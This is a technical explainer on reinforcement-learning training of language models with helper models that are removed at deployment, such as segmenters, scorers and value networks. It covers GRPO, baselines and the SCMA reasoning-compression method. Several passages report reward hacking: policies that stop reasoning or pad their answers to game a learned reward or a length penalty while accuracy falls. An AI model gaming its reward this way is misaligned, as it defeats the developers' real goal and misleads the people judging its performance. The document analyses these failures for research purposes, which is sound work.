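# Training-only helper agents: reinforcement learning with segmenters, scorers and critics that are removed at deployment

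## How a language model is trained on rewards

Some methods train a language model alongside other models that are removed before deployment. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which shortens a model's reasoning. Suppose the model is asked how much Janet makes a day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each. The model writes out its reasoning (16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, 9 × 2 = 18 dollars) and answers. A second role splits the reasoning into chunks, and a third rates each chunk from 1 to 5 for its importance to the solution. The first model earns less reward for a correct answer when long stretches of its reasoning have low ratings. On this problem, a model trained for correctness alone reasoned redundantly, doing the same subtraction and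 multiplication three times. Only the first role is deployed.

The model being trained for deployment is called the main policy, or just the policy. The other two roles are helpers. The segmenter divides the text into pieces, and the scorer gives each piece a number. They influence the policy through its reward, so this section starts with how a reward changes a model.

### From a number to a change in the weights

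In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as its introductory example. The thermostat switches a heater on or off and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. It begins by switching at random and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Each answer gets one number, the reward.

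A language model differs from the thermostat in two ways. It starts out capable because it has already trained on a great deal of text. Somebody also has to design its reward, while the thermostat's reward comes directly from the state of the room, and that design can include helpers.

Training aims to raise the average reward. The difficulty is that a reward carries no instructions: "1 point" does not indicate which of several billion weights to alter. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an update of the following form:

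$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

θ stands for the policy's weights, x for the prompt, y for the sampled answer and π for the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. The number A measures how good y was. The update makes y more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the step is larger the further A is from zero.

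The average reward is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. Changing the model's weights alters how often each answer comes up but not the reward it earns, so only the probabilities need differentiating, and sampling answers from the policy gives an estimate of the gradient. The reward can therefore come from a rule, a person or another model. If a scorer writes three paragraphs of analysis and then the number 4, only the 4 enters this formula. The policy may also read the analysis, but that is a different mechanism.

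The raw reward could serve as A, but the updates would be noisy. If rewards are either 0 or 1, no update directly makes a sampled answer less likely, and the policy moves towards whichever correct answers it happened to sample. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, which is roughly the reward expected on that prompt. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the answer leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and can reduce the noise considerably. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the answer did than usual.

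### GRPO: comparing answers within a group

For years the usual baseline came from a value network, a second network that predicts the expected reward from each point in the answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early chatbot training, uses one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave two reasons for dropping the value network. The network is typically about as large as the policy, which adds to the memory and computation needed. It is also hard to train well, because it must predict the reward at every token, while the reward itself usually arrives only at the last one.

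The replacement was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take four answers to the duck problem, of which the first and last are right, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, −1, −1, +1. Every token in the first and fourth answers gets a push upwards and every token in the other two a push downwards. (Conventions for the standard deviation vary, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by three instead of four inside it would give ±0.87, with the same signs.)

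Now suppose all four answers are right. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so the differences and the standard deviation are all zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and the usual convention is to set the advantages to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update then vanishes whatever the weights are. Four wrong answers have the same effect, because the policy can learn from the rewards only when they differ within the group.

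In the *DAPO* (2025) experiments, the number of prompts for which every sampled answer was correct rose as training went on, so each batch held fewer prompts the model could learn from. *DAPO* kept sampling until the batch contained only prompts with both correct and incorrect answers, and training then reached the same performance sooner.

A helper can also solve this problem, because it can separate answers that a right-or-wrong check scores equally. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) argues that a diversity bonus lets learning resume because the bonus still varies within a group when correctness does not. The last row below shows the result when a scorer adds up to a tenth of a point to each of four correct answers.

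| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.10, 1.05, 1.05, 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.035 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The scorer's rewards in the last row differ only slightly, yet the advantages are larger than those in the first row, where the difference was between right and wrong, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. On prompts that the policy has already mastered, a helper's slight preference can therefore steer the update at full strength, whether or not that preference is any good. Lambert discusses a variant of GRPO that leaves the division out. The advantages in the last row would then be +0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, compared with ±0.5 in the first. However, the lone correct answer to a hard question, in the second row, would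 lose its extra weight, and such answers may be among the most useful to learn from.

Two further techniques keep the policy from changing too fast. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set amount in the desired direction. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the policy diverges from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. Many recent training recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty.

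In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with 64 sampled answers per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Group baselines have since become the norm. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose title uses "critic" in the older sense of a value network, reports that recent reasoning systems mostly train without one, though a minority of researchers are trying to make value networks work better.

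### Rewards from a rule and rewards from a model

GRPO can use rewards from any source. The simplest source is a rule. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and must put its final answer in a box. A few lines of code extract the number, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the rule can run the code against test cases. Such rewards take little compute and are hard to dispute, but they need a reference answer or a test for every prompt. They also depend only on what the rule checks, so a muddled argument that happens to reach 77 earns the same reward as a sound one.

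Many tasks have no such rule. Lambert contrasts the primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good answer is clear, accurate and complete, which a string comparison can't check. The reward then has to come from people or from a model. The model can be a reward model, which is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, or a general language model prompted to act as judge, often with a rubric. One rubric in Lambert's book, for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition, includes an item that is close to a rule ("exactly five distinct artifacts") and one that is a matter of judgement (whether the language stimulates curiosity). Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs under a cent.

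The other reason to use a model is to score intermediate steps, even when a rule can check the final answer. GRPO with one reward per answer gives every token in the answer the same advantage, so the third recalculation of the duck money gets the same credit as the first. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that single-score rewards punish correct steps in failed answers and reinforce incorrect steps in successful ones. Avoiding this requires assessing each step separately, and there is rarely an answer key for a step such as "so she uses seven eggs in total".

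A process reward model fills that gap by estimating the probability that each step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of that probability as one possible reward, so a step at 90% gets about −0.1 and a step at 10% about −2.3. *DeepSeekMath* also tried step rewards. It normalised them, then set each token's advantage to the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones. Step scores make credit finer but not exact. For example, if three steps have normalised rewards of +1, +0.5 and −1, the tokens in the first step get an advantage of +0.5, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third −1. The second step was better than average, but training still pushes the probability of its tokens down because the third step had a low reward.

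Any model used to provide rewards can be wrong in consistent ways. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many samples, but bias remains, and the policy gradient will push the policy towards whatever the bias favours. In the same textbook, Lambert warns that a process reward model may favour steps that look plausible over steps that are valid. *VeriGate* (2026) raises a similar concern about policies that exploit artefacts in step scores.

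The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes computing rewards with rules wherever a question allows it, and with a reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using only rules for correctness and format to train its first model, R1-Zero, on reasoning tasks. The team rejected learned reward models, both for whole answers and for individual steps, because they had observed that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. This is one company's experience, and it does not help with tasks that rules cannot score, but it suggests that using a model-based reward needs a justification.

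### Several learners at once: the Markov game

So far only the policy learns. If the segmenter and the scorer also update their weights during training, each learner's results depend on the others, and the standard way to describe this is as a Markov game. In a Markov game, several agents each receive an observation, take an action and receive a reward, and what happens next depends on all of their actions.

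In Chen and colleagues' system, the agents take turns. The policy observes the problem, and its action is to write out its reasoning. The segmenter observes that text, and its action is to divide the text into marked chunks without changing a word. The scorer observes the chunks and gives each one a score from 1 to 5.

The agents in a Markov game may have a common reward, where all receive the same number, or separate rewards. Separate rewards may agree, be unrelated or conflict, as when one agent gains exactly what another loses. Chen and colleagues mostly use a common reward, which depends on correctness and the weighted length of the reasoning, but each role also earns a small separate reward for following its own output format. A helper whose weights stay fixed receives no reward, so it is part of the policy's environment rather than a player in the game.

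### Proxy objectives, gold measures and reward hacking

A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that training rewards in place of what the designers want. In the duck example, the designers want reasoning without waste, but training rewards a correct answer with little text in low-rated chunks. These goals match only to the extent that the ratings reflect what the solution needs.

A gold measure is an independent measure of the true goal, such as a panel of people reading a sample of answers or a test that plays no part in the reward. Designers use it to check the proxy but must keep it out of training, because a measure that the policy trains on becomes a proxy itself.

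Reward hacking is a rise in the trained reward while the true objective stagnates or falls. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, and the problem is what the reward measures. The true objective often improves for a while before it declines, so early success is weak evidence that the reward tracks the true objective. The failure can also be obvious. Li and colleagues used a value network's raw score as the reward, which was lower for longer answers even when they were equally correct, and the policy stopped reasoning.

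## What counts as a training-only helper

Before Li and colleagues used their value network as a reward, PPO had used it in the ordinary way, to make updates less noisy. Its weights did not change between the two uses. Whether a model is a training-only helper, and of what kind, therefore depends on how the training method uses it. A training-only helper meets three conditions:

1. During training it acts on the policy's outputs, for instance by dividing, scoring or criticising them.
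2. It affects the deployed policy only through updates to the policy's weights.
3. The deployed system runs without it.

The segmenter and scorer of Chen and colleagues meet all three criteria, as does a frozen reward model. The code that checks whether the boxed answer is 77 also scores answers, but it does not qualify because it is a rule rather than a model.

The second condition allows a critic's comments to enter the policy's prompt during training, as long as they affect the deployed model only through its weights. A helper would fail this condition if it wrote a list of tips during training and the developers pasted that list into the deployed model's prompt. The helper would not run at deployment, but its text would still directly shape the model's answers.

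### Cases that fall outside

A teacher fails the first condition if the policy only imitates it. In the first training stage of *Visual Para-Thinker++* (2026), a system that answers questions about images, a stronger model writes worked examples and the policy learns to reproduce them. The stronger model doesn't act on the policy's own attempts. A teacher that graded those attempts would qualify. An agent that sets tasks also fails, because it chooses the policy's inputs.

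The extra output layer in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to being a training-only helper but doesn't qualify. The layer, added to an agent that solves puzzles on a grid, learns to predict a short description of the agent's situation, including its position, its goal and what it is carrying. Its prediction errors change internal layers that the policy also uses, and the policy can act without it. But except for a slot for whether the last action made progress, it describes the agent's state instead of assessing what the agent did. The designers also see it as an advantage that people can read the description while the agent runs.

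A verifier that picks the best of several answers at run time fails the second and third conditions. The same verifier could have been a helper during training, by supplying rewards, but a developer who discards it afterward gives up any improvement from its selections at run time.

*Visual Para-Thinker++* as a whole fails the third condition. One set of weights serves as a main role that divides up the visual task, four workers that each examine a quarter of the image or scan all of it in a different order, and a summary role that combines the workers' results. The workers' own reward, based on whether each agrees with the majority, is used only in training. The workers themselves remain at deployment because the summary role uses their reasoning and answers.

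### Why a baseline leaves the objective alone

The value network in PPO meets all three conditions because it reads the policy's partial answers, affects only the updates, and has no use at deployment. But it differs from a reward model in one important respect, which a very small example shows.

The table uses a policy with one weight, one prompt and two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong. The true reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Raising the weight makes the right answer more likely. While the answers are equally likely, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. The table multiplies these gradients by various choices of A from the policy-gradient formula.

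| Number used as A | Update after the right answer | Update after the wrong answer | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Reward minus 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reward minus 10 | −4.5 | +5 | +0.25 |
| Score from a judge that prefers the wrong answer | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

In this example, a good baseline (0.5) removes all the noise from the updates. A very poor one (10) makes the updates very noisy but doesn't change their average. The bad judge reverses the average update, so more samples would only make the policy move more reliably towards the wrong answer.

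*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the general proof in a line. Subtracting a baseline B changes the expected update by the following amount, with a minus sign in front:

$$B\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; B\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; B\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so no update can raise them all. The proof moves the baseline B outside the sum, so B must not depend on the sampled answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states the same rule.

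GRPO's group mean breaks that rule, since it includes the answer's own reward. The damage turns out to be trivial. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the other three answers average 1/3, which gives the first answer an advantage of 2/3, while the group mean gives it 1/2. Every advantage in the group shrinks by the same quarter, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. (This is before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.)

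A value network satisfies the rule one token at a time, because it predicts the reward from the text so far, before the policy draws the next token. In practice there is a complication. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions that learning to estimate advantages usually introduces bias. PPO normally builds its advantages from one-step differences of this form:

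$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V is the value network's prediction, r is the reward at that step and γ is a discount on later rewards. Errors in the prediction made after the token can favour some tokens over others, and a setting called λ controls how much effect they have. At λ = 1 the later predictions cancel, leaving the actual outcome minus V(s_t), so V(s_t) is a true baseline. At λ = 0 only the single step is used, and the errors have their full effect. Even then, the value network is trained to predict a reward that comes from another source.

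Besides reducing noise, value networks can help select which tokens a policy learns from. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two small value networks alongside a larger policy and selected tokens based on how much the networks' predictions differed. When they reused each batch of data heavily, accuracy rose by about 6 points if they left out the 20% of tokens on which the two networks agreed most closely. This selection doesn't change what counts as a good answer.

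A judge has no such protection, because its score is supposed to depend on the answer. Any error that also depends on the answer becomes part of the objective.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Using something in training and then leaving it behind is a much older idea than language models. In multi-agent learning, it is usually called centralised training for decentralised execution. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces it through the planning literature to work on team decisions in the 1950s and 1960s, where a planner finds a solution for the whole team and then gives each member a part.

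Two papers from 2017 brought value networks into this scheme. Lowe, Wu and colleagues introduced MADDPG in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. It addresses two problems in training several agents at once. Each agent's surroundings seem to change for no reason, because the other agents are learning too, and its rewards are noisy, because they depend on everybody's actions. In a simple game where agents pick one of two actions at random and earn a reward only if they all match, the chance that a single-sample update points in the right direction roughly halves with each agent added. MADDPG gives each agent a value network that receives all the agents' observations and actions. Once every action is known, the world responds in the same way however the agents' policies change. At execution, the value networks are removed and each agent acts on its own observations.

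The other method, COMA, comes from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). It uses one central value network for the whole team. To work out each agent's contribution, it computes a baseline by averaging over the actions that agent could have taken while holding the other agents' actions fixed. This baseline does not depend on the action the agent actually took.

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, applied the same idea to a single robot arm. In a simulator, the value network received the exact positions and velocities of the arm and the block, while the policy received only camera images. A real robot usually lacks the exact state, but it doesn't need that information because it runs only the policy. Policies trained with randomised textures, lighting and camera positions worked on a physical arm without any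 real-world training data. *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) states explicitly that the value network is not needed after training and can be discarded.

In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They trained several models to work together, using a central value network that they call "just a training construct". The reward comes from rules or a pretrained reward model. One argument for the value network is that it needs fewer model calls than GRPO-style comparison, which samples a new group of answers at every turn of a conversation, with each answer leading to a different next turn. By their formula, GRPO-style comparison with two models and four samples per turn needs 8 calls for one turn and 680 for four turns. In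 short writing tasks, the central value network had little advantage. In coding and Minecraft tasks, where rewards were sparse or came late, group sampling needed many more samples, and training with a separate value network for each model failed to converge.

Amato notes that nobody has formally defined centralised training for decentralised execution, and takes it to cover any information or coordination available during learning but not during execution. Chen and colleagues' helpers would fit a definition that broad. But in MADDPG, COMA and the collaborating language models, every agent that learns to act is also deployed, and only extra information and a prediction are removed. Chen and colleagues remove two of the three agents, both of which helped determine part of the reward.

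### A value network as the only reward

Li and colleagues' method, reward-free policy optimisation (RFPO), uses a value network to supply the reward instead of a baseline. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, using a rule to check the answers. Over 800 steps, the value network learned from 563,200 checked answers. Its training target at every token was the final result, so its output approximated the probability that the answer would be correct. They then froze the value network and continued training the policy, using the network's prediction at the last token as the reward. This stage needs no answer key, but the policy still trains on a reward, despite the method's name.

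The network ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 96% of the time on answers from the late stages of PPO, but it was substantially biased against long answers. Among answers to the same problem with the same result, score and length had a correlation of −0.43. This kind of error mostly adds noise when the score is used as a baseline, but it encourages the policy to write less when the score is used as the reward. In the run on the raw score where the policy stopped reasoning, answers shrank by 73% within 100 steps and accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points. Yet the network's average score rose to 0.70 above the true rate of correct answers.

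The remedy combines a length correction with a threshold. Li and colleagues sorted 512 answers by length and measured how the score changed with length, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Long answers are wrong more often, so a correction fitted to all the answers together would have removed that useful signal along with the bias. The reward is 1 if the corrected score is above 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. These rewards agreed with the rule on 93.4% of the 512 answers.

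The threshold and the length correction were both necessary. With only the threshold, answers still became 20% shorter in 100 steps. With only the length correction, one run reached 29.2% on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, which beat the 25.0% peak of PPO with an answer key. It then fell to 16.2%, below its starting point of 21.2%. Its answers had grown by a third, and by step 250 they stated their own conclusion 68 times on average, because longer answers earned slightly higher scores. The threshold prevents this because raising a score that is already above it earns no extra reward.

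With both parts in place, three runs stayed stable for more than 300 steps. A checkpoint from one of them averaged 41.1% across four test sets, against 41.8% for PPO with an answer key. That is close, but both started from 40.0%, so there was little improvement to match. The reward also became more lenient as the policy changed. At the start it passed up to 1 percentage point more answers than were correct, and by step 300 about 5 points more. The network still ranked answers as well as before, but the fixed threshold let more wrong ones through.

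### Removing a role and removing a model

Li and colleagues' value network is separate from the policy, and once it is deleted, only the effects of the training updates remain in the policy. Chen and colleagues instead use one network as the policy, the segmenter and the scorer, and only the prompt determines its role. At each training step, their method computes advantages for all three roles and applies all three sets of updates to the same weights.

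"Removing" the scorer then means no longer sending the scorer's prompt. This saves as much computation at deployment as deleting a separate model would, but the deployed network can still score reasoning if prompted to. Its weights also retain whatever it learned from being trained to score, including what sort of text earns a 5. Experiments are needed to show whether the policy uses this when it writes its reasoning. Sharing weights creates a separate risk of collapse during training.

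Nasir and colleagues' extra layer is an intermediate case. It can be removed, but it sits on top of layers it shares with the policy. Training the extra layer also changes those shared layers, and the changes remain after it is deleted.

### Four design choices

Helpers vary in four largely independent ways. The two exceptions are that a frozen helper needs no reward, and that a helper sharing the policy's weights can't be frozen, because every update to the policy changes the helper too. A frozen copy of the policy counts as a separate model. Designers can combine the other options freely. For example, a separate co-trained scorer could earn reward for accurate scores, for the policy's success or, like an adversarial critic, for exposing the policy's failures. The table compares Chen and colleagues' main system with RFPO and with a variant they tested that uses off-the-shelf helpers.

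| Choice | Options | Chen and colleagues, main system | Chen and colleagues, frozen variant | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the helper produces | Chunks, scores, written feedback or a verdict | Chunks and scores from 1 to 5 | Chunks and scores from 1 to 5 | A verdict on the whole answer, plus a baseline at each token |
| Frozen or co-trained | Fixed weights, or updates alongside the policy | Co-trained | Frozen | Frozen after earlier training |
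| Separate or shared weights | Its own network, or the policy's network with another prompt | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| What it is rewarded for | Nothing, accuracy, the policy's success or the policy's failure | The policy's reward, plus correct formatting | Nothing | Nothing; it had earlier learned to predict correctness |

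## Segmenting and scoring: compressing a model's reasoning

In January 2026, Chen and colleagues posted a method called SCMA, short for Self-Compression via MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning). It addresses a side effect of rewarding only correct answers. After a model reaches an answer, checking it again doesn't reduce the reward and occasionally corrects a mistake, so training doesn't remove the extra checks. Whoever runs the model then pays for those tokens on every question.

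### Why not just charge for length?

The simple remedy is to deduct something for length:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \alpha\, f(|y|)$$

Here R_acc is the reward for correctness, |y| is the length of the answer, f normalizes that length, and α sets the weight of the length penalty. The formula penalizes every token equally, whether it belongs to a third recalculation of the duck money or to a step the solution needs.

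*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that was given a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. Within 50 training steps, its answers to grade-school word problems shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward on those problems rose from about 0.15 to about 0.21, because using fewer tokens reduced the penalty by more than the wrong answers reduced the reward. This is a clear case of reward hacking, although the model was very small and the token penalty large.

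Gentler length penalties can also damage a model's reasoning, but more slowly. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracks the correlation between length and correctness during training. Early on, longer answers are more often wrong, so shorter answers and higher accuracy mostly go together. The correlation then weakens, and the same penalty begins to remove reasoning that the model needs.

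Chen and colleagues saw an extreme version in one of their baselines, RL+LP, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025. It rewards each correct answer according to how its length compares with the group's average. In the middle to late part of training, after accuracy had levelled off, answer length collapsed and the policy stopped reasoning before it answered. The timing is unsurprising because once nearly every answer is right, length is the main difference left within a group, and GRPO then gives that difference full weight.

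A second baseline used the length penalty from LC-R1. It cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to 121 tokens on GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems that includes Janet's ducks, and accuracy there fell from 92.4% to 82.1%. On harder competition problems, the same model still wrote thousands of tokens and did at least as well as before, so accuracy fell only on the kind of problem it had trained on. On two newer base models, though, both flat-penalty baselines cut average length by roughly a quarter to a third and kept GSM8K accuracy within a point of where it started.

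### What each role sees

The policy receives the problem and a one-line instruction to think step by step and put the final answer in a box.

The segmenter has instructions to divide the policy's text into "minimal reasoning units". These are the smallest pieces that a reader could understand or evaluate in isolation, such as sentences, clauses or short phrases.

On the scorer's scale, 1 means negligible impact on the overall reasoning, 3 an average contribution and 5 a central role.

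Neither helper receives the question or the correct answer, so their only information about the problem is what the policy restates. Reasoning models usually do restate it. The scorer is also prompted to rate importance, not correctness, so it could reasonably give a 5 to a mistaken step that the whole argument depends on. This matters less because the scores count only when the final answer is right.

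Both helpers must copy out the entire text with tags around each chunk, so each sampled answer takes roughly three times as much generated text as under plain GRPO.

### The reward

For an incorrect answer, the reward is 0. For a correct one, it is:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i (5 - w_i)\,|s_i|}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The score of chunk i is w_i, its length is |s_i|, and L_max is the length of the longest correct answer in the group. The penalty for each token is 5 minus its chunk's score, so text rated 5 has no penalty and text rated 1 has a penalty of four units per token.

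Suppose α is 0.1 and the policy gives two correct answers to a problem, each earning an answer reward of 1. The first has 600 tokens, in chunks of 200, 300 and 100 that score 5, 2 and 4. The second has 400 tokens, in chunks of 200, 100 and 100 that score 5, 4 and 3.

| Answer | Tokens × price | Weighted length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 600 tokens | 200×0 + 300×3 + 100×1 | 1,000 | 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 1,000/600) = 0.933 |
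| Second, 400 tokens | 200×0 + 100×1 + 100×2 | 300 | 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 300/600) = 1.05 |

If every token had a weight of one, the rewards would be 1.0 and 1.033. The weighting more than triples the gap, mostly because of the 300 tokens that scored 2. It can also rank a longer answer above a shorter one, which no flat penalty would do. For example, a 600-token answer with a 5 on every chunk would earn 1.1 and beat the shorter answer.

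At α = 0.1, a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1.1, so it always earns more than a wrong one. This stops being true once α exceeds one third. At 0.4, the longest correct answer in a group would earn −0.2 if all its chunks scored 1, which is less than a wrong answer would earn. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.40 on a 4-billion-parameter model. GSM8K answers shortened from 630 tokens to 434 and accuracy barely changed, so correct answers presumably seldom earned less than wrong ones.

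Chen and colleagues also derive the reward from a constrained problem, in which the policy maximises accuracy while keeping weighted length within a limit, and α is the penalty for exceeding that limit. The reward matches this problem only loosely, because the constraint counts the length of every answer, while the reward penalises length only in correct ones.

A policy can lower its weighted length by writing less low-rated text. The weighted length also falls if the scorer gives higher scores to the same text, which may happen when the scorer trains on the same reward.

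### The training loop

Each training step uses 256 problems, and the policy writes five answers to each. Once the helpers have processed an answer, a rule checks whether it is correct, and the formula above gives the reward that all three roles share. The separate format rewards are yes-or-no. They require the policy to enclose its thinking in the designated markers, the segmenter to tag all of the text, and the scorer to rate every chunk. GRPO then updates the roles' shared weights.

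If the group in the example also included two wrong answers, the rewards would be 0.933, 1.05, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be +0.88, +1.11, −1.00 and −1.00. Correctness has the larger effect in this group, and the chunk scores only change how strongly training reinforces the correct answers. With only the two correct answers in the group, the advantages would be −1 and +1, so training would push the first answer down as hard as it pushes down a wrong answer in the mixed group.

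That push reaches every token of the first answer, including the 200 that the scorer rated 5. SCMA scores each chunk but still reduces each answer to a single number. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) links overthinking to this limitation of GRPO. SCMA therefore has to rely on averages. Necessary steps appear in both high-reward and low-reward answers, so the pushes on them tend to cancel, while padding appears mainly in low-reward answers. This can work, but it is a noisy way to use the scores already available for each chunk.

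The helpers' credit is even rougher, because GRPO compares five segmentations, each of a different text. In the four-answer group, leaving format rewards aside, the segmenter and scorer get −1.00 for their work on the wrong answers no matter how well they did it, because a wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the scores.

### Results against plain GRPO

Chen and colleagues trained four open models on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. Two were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They tested on GSM8K, on MATH500 (500 high-school competition problems), on AMC23 and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. The table gives average accuracy and average tokens per answer over the five tests.

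| Base model | Before training | GRPO | RL+LP | SCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 56.03%, 6,054 | 61.34%, 5,680 | 55.36%, 4,695 | 60.36%, 5,381 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 69.59%, 5,412 | 70.32%, 5,125 | 68.81%, 4,544 | 74.51%, 4,578 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.38%, 6,465 | 74.42%, 5,877 | 73.07%, 4,436 | 76.09%, 3,944 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.40%, 6,354 | 75.54%, 6,100 | 74.83%, 4,649 | 75.42%, 3,889 |

The main claim is that SCMA shortens answers by 11.1% to 39.0% and raises accuracy by 4.33 to 10.02 percentage points compared with the untrained model. Plain GRPO, with no helpers and no length penalty, achieves much of the same accuracy gain. On Qwen3-8B it achieves all of it, reaching 75.54% with 6,100 tokens, while SCMA reached 75.42% with 3,889. On the smallest model, SCMA was a percentage point less accurate than GRPO and its answers were only 5% shorter.

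On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the apparent exception, SCMA's 4.2-point average lead over GRPO comes from four more correct answers on one AIME set, one more on the other and two more on AMC23. These tests are small. AMC23 has 40 problems and each AIME set has 30, so a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on its test and 0.67 points in the five-test average. On GSM8K and MATH500, which are much larger, SCMA was slightly behind on this model. Across all four models, SCMA trailed GRPO by 0.15 to 1.5 points on GSM8K, and the differences on MATH500 ranged from −0.6 to +0.8 points. SCMA shows no sign of an accuracy gain over GRPO on the tests large enough to detect one.

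The evidence for shorter answers is much stronger, at least for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-4B's answers on MATH500 averaged 1,629 tokens after SCMA and 3,911 after GRPO, although training used only grade-school problems.

SCMA was also more accurate on MATH500 than RL+LP, the flat penalty it was designed to replace, by 0.8 to 3.4 points across all four base models. With the DeepSeek models it used more tokens than RL+LP, so it partly traded length for accuracy. With the Qwen3 models it used fewer tokens and was still slightly more accurate.

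### Frozen helpers, and two sets of figures

Chen and colleagues tested whether training the helpers matters by training only the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Off-the-shelf models with fixed weights, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, did the segmenting and scoring.

| Helpers | Average accuracy | Average tokens | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained, sharing the policy's weights | 73.38% | 5,432 | 588 |
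| Frozen GPT-4o | 72.78% | 5,611 | 702 |
| Frozen Qwen 8B | 73.21% | 5,763 | 798 |
| Frozen Qwen 4B | 71.01% | 5,683 | 855 |
| Frozen Qwen 1.7B | 70.44% | 6,081 | 984 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that cooperative training matters more than the size of the helpers, but their accuracy figures only weakly support this. Co-trained helpers beat the frozen 8B model by 0.17 points, about a quarter of one AIME problem, and the frozen 4B model by 2.4 points, which is still only a handful of competition problems. On GSM8K, the two weakest sets of helpers produced the highest accuracy, by 0.2 points.

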